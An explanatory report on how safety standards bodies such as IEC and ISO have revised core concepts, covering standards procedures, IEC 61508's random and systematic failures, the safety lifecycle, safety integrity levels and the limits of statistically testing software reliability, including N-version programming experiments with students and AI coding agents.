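# How Safety Standards Bodies Have Revised Core Concepts When New Technology Broke Them

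## What safety standards are, who writes them, and when a concept in them fails

A safety standard is a published set of technical rules for building, testing or operating something that could hurt people, such as a lift, a pacemaker or the shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers can use it to apply what others have learned from tests and accidents, and a buyer or an official can check a product against it instead of working out from scratch whether the product is safe. Most standards rest on a few assumptions about what a failure is, which accidents can happen and what counts as evidence. Software, large nuclear reactors and machine learning each made one of those assumptions false, and each time the organisations responsible had to decide what to do about standards that whole industries were already following.

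Some of those organisations are standards bodies, which write agreed technical rules that are not binding in themselves. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields, and RTCA, a US organisation, covers aircraft electronics. Others are regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules are binding.

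The members of IEC and ISO are national bodies, one per country, which send experts to draft the standards. Many of these experts work for companies with products in the field. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* describes how this works for IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. An IEC subcommittee is responsible for the text, a committee at the British national body, BSI, supplies the UK's input, and the association, an industry group, nominates people to the British committee. The association also works on schemes for assessing whether products conform, so some of the same people help write the rules and decide what counts as meeting them. Involving industry brings in knowledge that civil servants lack, but it also draws complaints about who can take part and who can observe. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness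 in how European AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How a voluntary document gains force

The strongest route is law. In the European Union, legislators write broad safety requirements into a directive or regulation and leave the technical detail to three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If a product complies with the resulting "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements, and member states must let it circulate freely. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* states that makers may choose another technical solution. They must then prove that the product meets the law, according to *European standards*, from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Few makers will want that burden if a standard is available.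 In a proposal on file with Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, the Commission counted more than 3,600 harmonised standards. World trade law also gives international standards some weight, since members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist.

Firms can have products certified to a standard even when no law requires it. The consultancy Gofore (2025) points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, yet firms use it widely, and independent assessors such as Germany's TÜV organisations examine components against it. A certified component is easier to sell in several industries. Buyers can also write a standard into a contract, which makes it binding on the supplier. The EU's catalogue of computing standards for public purchasers includes IEC (2010), the general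 part of IEC 61508.

Liability is the loosest way for a standard to gain force. A court deciding whether a maker took reasonable care will usually want to know what the published standard required. Neither complying with the standard nor departing from it guarantees the outcome, but a maker who departed from it will have to explain why.

A regulator's rule, unlike a standard, has the force of law and does not need the industry's consent. The NRC, which gets its powers from Congress, publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then decides by a vote of its commissioners. A plant operator who breaks the rule can be fined or lose the licence. A regulator can also make a standard compulsory by citing it in regulations, as the NRC has done with parts of a mechanical engineers' code for pressure vessels. In the EU, the Commission can in some fields write "common specifications" itself when no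 adequate standard is ready. In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium sees a risk of fragmentation if the EU extends that fallback before reforming the standards system as a whole.

### How IEC and ISO make a standard

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure and is the first single rulebook for both organisations. It came into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO had announced to its committees in a May circular (ISO, 2026). Other standards bodies follow broadly similar stages, according to the AI Standards Hub.

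Work starts with a proposal, usually from a national body or an existing committee. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part, vote by correspondence for twelve weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and four or five of the members in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft.

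When the group is satisfied, the text is circulated as a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks of comment, which is the main chance to argue about content. Drafts can be circulated repeatedly until the chair judges there is consensus, which the rulebook defines as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" from any important interest on matters of substance. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair may skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree.

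All national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on a draft, which ISO calls a draft international standard and IEC calls a committee draft for vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If twenty countries vote, six negative votes with technical reasons are enough to stop the draft. A draft that passes and needs no technical change can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft for a six-week vote with the same thresholds, and after that vote nobody may change the technical content. Publication follows within six weeks.

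The committee has 36 months to bring a project to the final vote, with one possible extension of a year. The central office cancels projects that take longer. Europe's own system has been slower. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). This was still a proposal in early December, when groups representing small firms asked for a stronger voice in the system in SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

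Each published standard has a "stability date", by which the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. From May 2027, these dates replace the older system of periodic reviews. The first date can be at most five years away, but each time the committee confirms the standard, it can set the next date up to twelve years ahead. A committee may open a revision sooner but is not required to.

IEC 61508 is an example of how slowly standards can be revised. IEC issued the second edition in 2010. The draft for vote on the third edition's general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), had finished its enquiry by May 2025. The final draft of the software part reached the IEC register in June 2026. The final vote on the general part (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November 2026, sixteen years after the second edition, though the committee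 was not drafting for all of that time. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has also been slow to change.

### Standards, specifications and reports

Committees can publish lesser documents as well as full standards. They often choose a lesser document when a technology is new and there is little agreement.

| Document | When a committee uses it | May it set requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan |
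|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | There is broad agreement on the content | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard has failed its vote | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting | No fixed limit |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
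| Technical report | The committee wants to publish background, survey results or reasons | No | Simple majority of participating members voting | No fixed limit |

An ISO publicly available specification (PAS) needs fewer votes than a technical specification. If twenty members vote, eleven can publish a PAS, while a technical specification needs fourteen. ISO's help page nevertheless describes a PAS as having the broader consensus behind it. A PAS may compete with another PAS on the same subject, but it may not conflict with an existing international standard.

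### When a technology breaks a core concept

Most requirements in a standard can change without affecting the others. A standard for home fire alarms, for example, might require a loudness of at least 85 decibels. If the committee raised the figure to 90, manufacturers would fit a louder sounder and the rest of the document would stay the same. A core concept is an assumption or category that many of the requirements depend on. In this example, it is the assumption that a dangerous fire gives off smoke early. The sensitivity test uses smoke, the mounting rules are based on how smoke rises, and the permitted delay is measured from when smoke reaches the sensor, so none of these clauses would make sense without that assumption. A core concept differs from an ordinary requirement in degree, and a fair test is how many other clauses would have to change if it changed.

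Suppose builders start heating houses with a fuel that burns without smoke and can fill a bedroom with poisonous gas. A smoke alarm that had passed every test, was certified and was correctly placed would not warn the people sleeping under it.

In this report, a core concept is *broken* when a technology makes its underlying assumption false, so that a system can comply with the standard and still lack the assurance that compliance should give. A false assumption is not enough by itself, because many engineering assumptions are slightly false but do no damage when designers leave a margin. An accident in a compliant product does not prove that a concept has broken either, since nearly every standard accepts some remaining risk. If the only problem is that a limit is too lax, the committee can tighten the limit and keep the concept.

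A concept also fails for particular technologies, not all of them. Smoke is still a good sign of danger in a house with a wood stove, which is one reason committees seldom feel able to discard the old concept. But a certificate looks the same whether or not the concept behind it holds. When no standard exists, a maker at least knows that the safety argument still has to be made, but a certificate based on a failed concept can lead the maker to think someone has already made it.

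### Four kinds of revision

The committee can *reinterpret* the concept, keeping the word but changing what it covers. For example, it might read "smoke" as any product of burning, including invisible gas. This can be quick, because under the 2026 rulebook a working group must answer an accepted request for clarification within four weeks. But a clarification may not add or change a requirement, and a formal correction may only fix an error or an ambiguity, so the quick route works only if the existing wording already allows the new meaning. The old tests may not fit the new meaning either, since blowing smoke at an alarm doesn't show whether it detects gas.

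Or it can *add* a second concept beside the first, here a gas test alongside the smoke test. Existing products keep their certificates, which makes agreement easier. A PAS suits this kind of revision because it needs only a simple majority, but it suits replacement badly because it may not conflict with existing standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is an example. The drawback of adding a concept is that somebody has to decide which concept applies to which hazard, and a hazard can end up covered by neither.

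To *replace* the concept, the committee would drop smoke and require, say, that the alarm leave people three minutes to get out, whatever is burning. In principle this is the cleanest solution, but it is also the most expensive, because the tests, the training and many of the certificates have to change too. It normally has to go through the full procedure, where a little over a quarter of the votes can block it. The voters include the countries whose manufacturers have the most to lose from new tests.

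Finally, the committee can *exclude* the technology by stating that the standard does not cover homes heated with the new fuel. The old assumption then holds for the homes that the standard still covers. The committee avoids claiming knowledge it lacks, but the excluded homes are left with no standard. Their landlords may keep buying the certified alarm anyway, because it is the one shops sell. In practice, committees often combine two of the four options, for instance by excluding a technology from the main standard while a separate group drafts something for it.

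### Three tests of success

Whether a revision worked is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the revision is adopted, meaning that the body publishes it and regulators, assessors and firms follow it. The evidence is easy to find in voting records, citations in law and certificates.

Another test is whether the revision *changes decisions*. A maker can adopt a revised standard by rewriting its documents and shipping the same alarm. The revision passes this test only if someone acts differently because of it, such as by redesigning a product, refusing a certificate or deciding not to build. The evidence is in design records and assessors' files, which companies rarely publish, so outsiders usually see only parts of it. Decisions can also change before formal adoption, when firms start designing to a draft.

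The remaining test, whether the revision *reduces harm*, is by far the hardest to apply, because serious accidents are rare and other things change at the same time as the standard. Suppose an industry averages one serious accident a year, and a revision halves the rate. The expected number over five years falls from 5 to 2.5. But if the accidents are independent and the revision did nothing, the industry would still have about a one in four chance of seeing three or fewer in those five years. Five years of accident counts are therefore weak evidence of whether the revision helped. For the rarest accidents, such as reactor core meltdowns, a committee cannot wait for enough accidents to measure the effect, so it has to judge a revision largely by the decisions that changed.

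## Failure: from worn-out parts to errors in design

Safety engineers first learned to calculate failure rates for parts that wear out. Relay contacts pit, springs lose tension and insulation cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer with records of a few thousand can estimate how many will fail in a year. The usual protection is a second relay, wired so that either one can shut the plant down.

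Suppose each of the two relays fails 1 in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, meaning that one relay's failure makes the other's no more likely, both fail 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in every 10,000 times. The second relay then cuts the risk a hundredfold. But if a tenth of each relay's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded cabinet, both fail about 11 in every 10,000 times, and the second relay cuts the risk only about ninefold.

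If two computers running the same program replace the relays, and the program contains an error that shows up on 1 in 100 of those occasions, the pair still fails 1 time in 100, because both computers receive the same readings and make the same mistake. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, since all three would give the same wrong answer. Redundancy works for hardware because parts tend to wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, warns in its abstract that the same conclusion is "not immediate for software".

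### Programs written separately

One answer to design errors in software is N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and computers run all the versions in parallel and use the majority output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and on Swedish railways around Gothenburg the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Some supporters expected each version to need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. The calculations behind this approach assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

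*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar reflections against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a given circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

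Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

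The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) that would show it. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs that also made the first one fail. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes on the same parts. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

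The experiment used one small problem, its longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no sign that the critics had tested whether their programs failed independently. A NASA-led group ran that test on 20 programs from four universities, written under a process close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected independence. The original result is therefore hard to blame on sloppy student work.

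*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment using the same specification, but with AI systems in place of the students. The table gives both sets of results in failures per million inputs.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed: expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
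| Inputs on which two or more programs failed: observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Given the individual failure rates, trios of independent programs should have failed about once per million inputs in the first experiment and less than once in the second. In the 2026 experiment, the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting compensated for the one very bad program, but it could not remove a geometry mistake that many of the AI systems had made in several programming languages.

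### Computers reach the shutdown system

Refineries and chemical plants had long used computers to run their processes, but not to protect them. Brazendale (1995) of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recalls in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that engineers doubted the computers' reliability and left protection to relief valves and relay circuits. During the 1980s firms increasingly gave computers safety functions. A computer could check critical components far more often than a technician could and handle more elaborate interlocks. But it had too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all, so passing a test at the end of development no longer showed that the design was right.

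HSE issued its first booklet on the subject, "Microprocessors in Industry", in 1981. Its inspectors then often found quite basic problems in chemical plants. *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, a paper by Jones from the late 1980s, reports that "a remarkable number of companies" did not adequately understand the systems they were using. Some managers assumed that their problems were over because a computer was in charge. Smaller firms often hired a contractor to install the system, and HSE worried that the firm would not understand the electronics and the contractor would not understand the chemistry.

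HSE had also begun to log incidents and by then had about fifty reports. Around half involved software problems, which for HSE included inadequate specifications and unauthorised changes to programs. About a third involved the way operators and computers exchanged information, and a similar share involved maintenance. Only a tenth came from faults in the computer hardware. The shares total more than 100% because some incidents had several causes. Fifty reports collected over a few months can't give reliable rates, but a method that counted only worn-out hardware would have missed most of these incidents.

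### From British guidelines to an international standard

In guidelines on programmable electronic systems published in 1987, HSE told designers to consider together how the system's channels were arranged, how reliable the hardware was, and the overall quality of the work. A designer was to assess the hazards, decide what safety functions the plant needed and how dependable they had to be, design the system, audit it with a questionnaire and check the result against the specification. The guidelines had no legal force. If an inspector found a danger, the firm could remove it in another equally effective way, and any enforcement would be for the danger itself.

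Over the next few years, industry groups in Britain and the United States produced their own documents (Easton, 2024, *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*). The IEC had set up a task group in 1985 to consider whether one general standard was feasible. Two working groups, one for software and one for whole systems, developed what became draft IEC 1508. The draft already included a safety lifecycle when Bell and Smith presented it to a fire safety conference in February 1991 (*Overview of Draft IEC International Standard*).

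Another seven years passed before publication. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) reports that most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk, industries had different habits, and plant owners feared that existing plants would have to meet the new rules. Some countries also objected that safety management was outside the working group's remit, so the drafters renamed the section "Management of Functional Safety" but kept its requirements. In other disputes, they chose wording that allowed several ways to comply. This made agreement possible, though Wilson and Black caution that the options are not all equal and may not satisfy every country's law.

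The IEC published IEC 61508 in parts from 1998 to 2000. The standard began with worries about software, but it covers all electrical and electronic safety systems, including those built from ordinary relays. This broad scope was reasonable because relay systems can have design errors too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. Designers of simple hardware could usually find such errors by analysis and testing. Software doesn't wear out, so every software failure comes from an error that somebody made.

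### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 kept the older concept of failure and added a second. A *random hardware failure* results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. Engineers can estimate its rate and can fix it by fitting an identical new part. Measures such as the mean time between failures usually describe only this kind. A *systematic failure* results from an error in specification, design, software, manufacture, installation, use or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents, not by fitting an identical new part.

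Systematic failure is also defined by exclusion. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which describes the draft, states that any failure of a safety system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. Every failure therefore belongs to one of the two categories, though some cases fit awkwardly.

If a factory contaminates a batch of capacitors so that they dry out after about two years instead of twenty, the resulting failures are systematic, because an error in manufacture caused them. They look random because the capacitors degrade physically and fail on different days. A replacement from the same batch will fail the same way, and two "independent" channels built from that batch may fail within weeks of each other. Failure rates from good batches don't predict this. Systematic and random failures are hard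 to separate because ordinary parts also vary, which is one reason random failures are spread over time. In practice, the boundary depends on what the manufacturer counts as within tolerance.

A measurable rate is not enough to make a failure random in the standard's sense, as electrical interference shows. Voltage spikes from a welding machine arrive without warning, and an engineer could count them and work out a yearly rate. But a spike need not wear anything out, and the same spike would upset the same equipment again. The ILO Encyclopaedia article classifies failures from environmental causes as systematic, and the remedies are design measures, such as keeping power cables away from signal wires. Whether engineers can measure a useful rate for software failures is a separate dispute, which this report covers along with safety integrity levels, the standard's four grades of dependability.

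Maintenance errors are the hardest to fit into the definition. A technician who tests a shutdown valve and forgets to reconnect it has caused a systematic failure. But the same technician may have done the job correctly fifty times before, so "the same circumstances" would have to include things like tiredness or an interruption. Sometimes both categories apply. If a relay wears out because nobody replaced it on schedule, the part has physically degraded, but the organisation has also made an error. An investigator who records only "relay worn out" will replace the relay without correcting the organisation's error.

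These cases suggest that the distinction between random and systematic failures is mainly about remedies. For random failures, designers can add spare channels, automatic diagnostics and regular tests, and calculate the effect. For systematic failures, they have to prevent the error or find it before it does harm. The draft also limited the credit that designers could take for duplication. Two electronic protection systems counted as a stronger combination only if they measured different things, used different technologies, shared no critical parts or services, had separate maintenance procedures and were physically separate. Otherwise, the designer had to show that a shared failure was very unlikely. Under that rule, designers got very little credit for adding a second computer that ran the same program.

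### The safety lifecycle

To reduce systematic failures, the drafters relied mainly on the *safety lifecycle*, a required sequence of work that runs from the first concept of a plant until its safety systems are retired. Each phase has an objective and a written output, which the next phase starts from. The team first analyses the hazards, then specifies the safety functions and assigns them to particular systems. It designs, builds and installs those systems, checks that they meet the specification, and operates and maintains them. Anyone who later wants to make a change must assess its effect on safety and return to the phase it affects. Someone other than the designers may also need to judge the result, usually a colleague in the same organisation but possibly an outside body for the most critical systems.

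Wilson and Black describe an incident of the kind the lifecycle is meant to catch. Programmers at a chemical plant had set a computer to leave every control as it was and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. They had also programmed it to increase the flow of cooling water just after a catalyst entered the reactor. One day a fault occurred after the catalyst had entered but before the water flow increased. The computer kept the flow low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve discharged the contents into the air. No component in the computer had to break for this to happen, and a second identical computer would have done the same.

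Under the lifecycle, the hazard analysis should cover what a fault would do at each stage of the reaction. The specification should then state what the cooling water must do if a fault arises after the catalyst goes in, and the final checks should include a simulated fault at that moment. But the plant's owners had carried out a hazard analysis and missed the problem. A lifecycle requires people to look for hazards at a set time and write down what they find, but it can't ensure that they think of every dangerous combination.

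The best-known evidence for the approach is HSE's analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, first published in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes as inadequate specification (44% of incidents), changes made after the system was in use (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). The specification and design categories total 59%, which is the basis for the widely repeated claim that about 60% of failures were built in before the system went into use.

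The figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. It represents about 20 of 34 incidents, and even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be between about 42% and 74%. The sample was not random, because HSE was compiling a booklet to show that obvious defects could have been prevented. The five categories are all phases of work, with none for parts that wore out, so the study could not measure how common random failures were. Brazendale acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical significance, but noted that other studies also traced most software faults to errors in specification. The evidence is strong enough to show that specifications need serious attention, but not to establish the proportion.

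HSE planned to replace the original analysis. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) set out a project to classify a larger number of incidents using the phases of IEC 61508. But when HSE published a new edition of the booklet, *Out of control* (2003), it kept the original analysis and described the findings as still valid.

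### Adoption and the second edition

IEC 61508 was adopted successfully. Process Engineering's trade report *Safety standards* (2002) records that it had replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis of HSE's advice and that suppliers were already selling certified products. Bell's *Introduction to IEC 61508* (2005) described it as an emerging key standard in many industrial sectors. There is less evidence that it reduced harm. The 34 incidents came before the standard, and HSE did not repeat the count afterwards in a form that would allow a comparison. The strongest case for the new concept is still that it covers failures the old concept left out, such as the one at the reactor.

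The second edition, in 2010, kept both categories. It introduced "systematic capability", a grade from 1 to 4 for how confident one can be, based on how a component was developed, that it has no dangerous systematic errors. Suppliers could now state this grade separately from the component's hardware failure rate, which helped buyers building safety systems from other firms' products.

### The third edition

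The changes that the IEC lists for the third edition's general part leave the split between random and systematic failure as it was, and most of them strengthen the defences against systematic failure. The new text sets more detailed requirements for the competence of the people doing the work, which already worried HSE in the 1980s, and levels of independence for those who check it. It clarifies the difference between the safety integrity level that a function needs and the systematic capability that a component has achieved. The hazard analysis now covers human factors and security, although the standard refers readers to other documents for detailed security rules. The new text also includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, which is covered in the later discussion of machine learning.

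One of the supporting parts changes how firms may argue that a component is trustworthy because it has worked for a long time elsewhere. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on this "proven in use" argument. The argument is riskier for systematic failures than for wear, because a component can run for years without receiving the one combination of inputs that makes it fail.

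The project record shows no result yet for the November 2026 vote on the general part and still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027.

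## Safety integrity levels: a target that testing cannot confirm

A warehouse conveyor needs less protection than a chemical reactor beside a town, so IEC 61508 requires designers to grade each safety function by how much risk it must remove. A safety function is one protective task, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The four grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding.

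Each level has two numerical definitions. Some functions, like the fuel valve, act only in an emergency. If emergencies come no more than once a year, the function is "low demand", and its measure is the chance that it fails when needed. Functions that act more often or all the time, such as a controller that keeps a turbine below a dangerous speed, are measured by the number of dangerous failures per hour.

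| SIL | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure when needed | Low demand: factor by which the function cuts risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Continuous: time per failure at the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
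| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower limits mean nobody may claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 10⁻⁵ per demand, under the standard. Read literally, the limits would instead require a SIL 4 controller to fail at least once in a billion hours.

### One grade with two meanings

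For hardware, an engineer can calculate whether a design meets its target. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks without anyone noticing, on average once in a million hours, and technicians test it once a year. The chance that the valve is stuck is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 0.9% just before the next one. The average is about 0.44%, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would lower the average to about 0.04%, which falls in the SIL 3 band. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides from the 61508 Association, covers calculations of this sort. They account only for random hardware failures.

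Engineers can't do the same calculation for a program, because a program doesn't stick or wear out. For software, the SIL instead determines how rigorously developers must work. The standard has tables of development and testing methods, and it recommends more of them, and more strongly, at higher levels. The *IEC61508 Guide* describes both roles of the SIL, with a higher level meaning a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and also requiring more rigorous engineering.

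Software takes its level from the safety function it helps carry out. If the developers cannot separate the relevant code from the rest of the program, the rest gets the same level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that the level brings a reliability target with it, but the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets it. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had shown this to an assessor's satisfaction.

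Even the low-demand measure suits software badly. Its formal definition is the average share of time the system is unable to respond. A stuck valve cannot respond, but a program with a design error is usually running and ready, and then gives the wrong answer. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* concludes from the definitions that, for a program that restarts between demands, the official average can be zero even though the program sometimes fails.

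When a supplier describes a continuously running program as "SIL 4 software", a buyer may reason like this:

1. The safety function must fail dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours.
2. The software carries out the function, so it must fail at least that rarely.
3. The developers used the methods that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 4.
4. Software developed by those methods fails dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours.
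5. So this software fails dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours.

The first two statements only set a target, and an assessor can check the third against the developers' records. The fourth lacks evidence. To test it directly, researchers would have to follow many programs written by the SIL 4 methods, each for hundreds of millions of hours, and count the failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the methods for a given SIL showed about a system's dependability. They also complained that the industry did not collect simple facts that would help, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. The stricter methods plausibly produce better software, but a buyer can't tell from this whether the improvement is twofold or a thousandfold,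 and the bands for neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten.

### How long a test would have to run

The alternative is to run the software and count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of p per hour, the chance that the program runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt).

Testers who have seen no failures want to rule out a rate of p or worse. If the true rate were p, they would have had a chance of e^(−pt) of getting a clean record anyway, and a smaller chance if the rate were higher. They choose a small chance, a, of being fooled in this way and run the test until e^(−pt) = a. Taking logarithms gives the time they need:

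t = −ln(a) / p

For 99% confidence, a is 0.01 and −ln(a) is about 4.6; for 95%, −ln(a) is about 3. The same formula gives the number of trials for a function that acts on demand, if p is the chance of failure per demand.

The lowest failure rate the standard lets anyone claim is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confirming that rate at 99% confidence takes 4.6 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 525 years. If one failure occurs and the testers leave the program unchanged, the total rises to about 760,000 years. If they fix the fault, the result is a new program, and they normally have to start the test again.

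Part 7 of the standard has a table of such figures in Annex D, which is advisory and was written mainly for existing software, such as operating systems and compilers. Under the annex, software built to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use. In the first edition, IEC (2000), the SIL 4 figure for continuous operation at 99% confidence is 4.6 × 10⁹ hours, the same as the calculation above. The annex uses the lower limit of each band, which is the hardest to show. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper limit, which is enough to get into the band and takes a tenth of the time.

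| SIL | Hours without failure at 99% confidence, Annex D | Hours without failure at 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 × 10⁹ (525,000 years) | 4.6 × 10⁸ (52,500 years) |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10⁸ (52,500 years) | 4.6 × 10⁷ (5,250 years) |
| 2 | 4.6 × 10⁷ (5,250 years) | 4.6 × 10⁶ (525 years) |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10⁶ (525 years) | 4.6 × 10⁵ (53 years) |

The choice of limit can determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants SIL 3 for an operating system based on about 10⁸ failure-free hours. That is twice what Ladkin and Littlewood's own table requires but less than a quarter of what Annex D requires.

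*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the Annex D table from the 2010 edition with an incorrect figure. It lists 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence but 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95%, and higher confidence never takes less testing. The formula and the 2000 edition both give 4.6 × 10⁶ hours. The figure of 4.6 × 10⁵ hours would be correct for the upper limit of the SIL 1 band.

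### Looking for a shortcut

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether testers could avoid these enormous times. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a system that may fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten.

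They then tried extrapolating with a "reliability growth" model, which projects how much less often a program will fail as programmers find and remove bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs. But each bug is harder to find than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

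Having several separately written programs vote doesn't solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson had already shown that such programs share mistakes, and Butler and Finelli added that testing could not show whether very reliable programs did. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and testers who assume independence will estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

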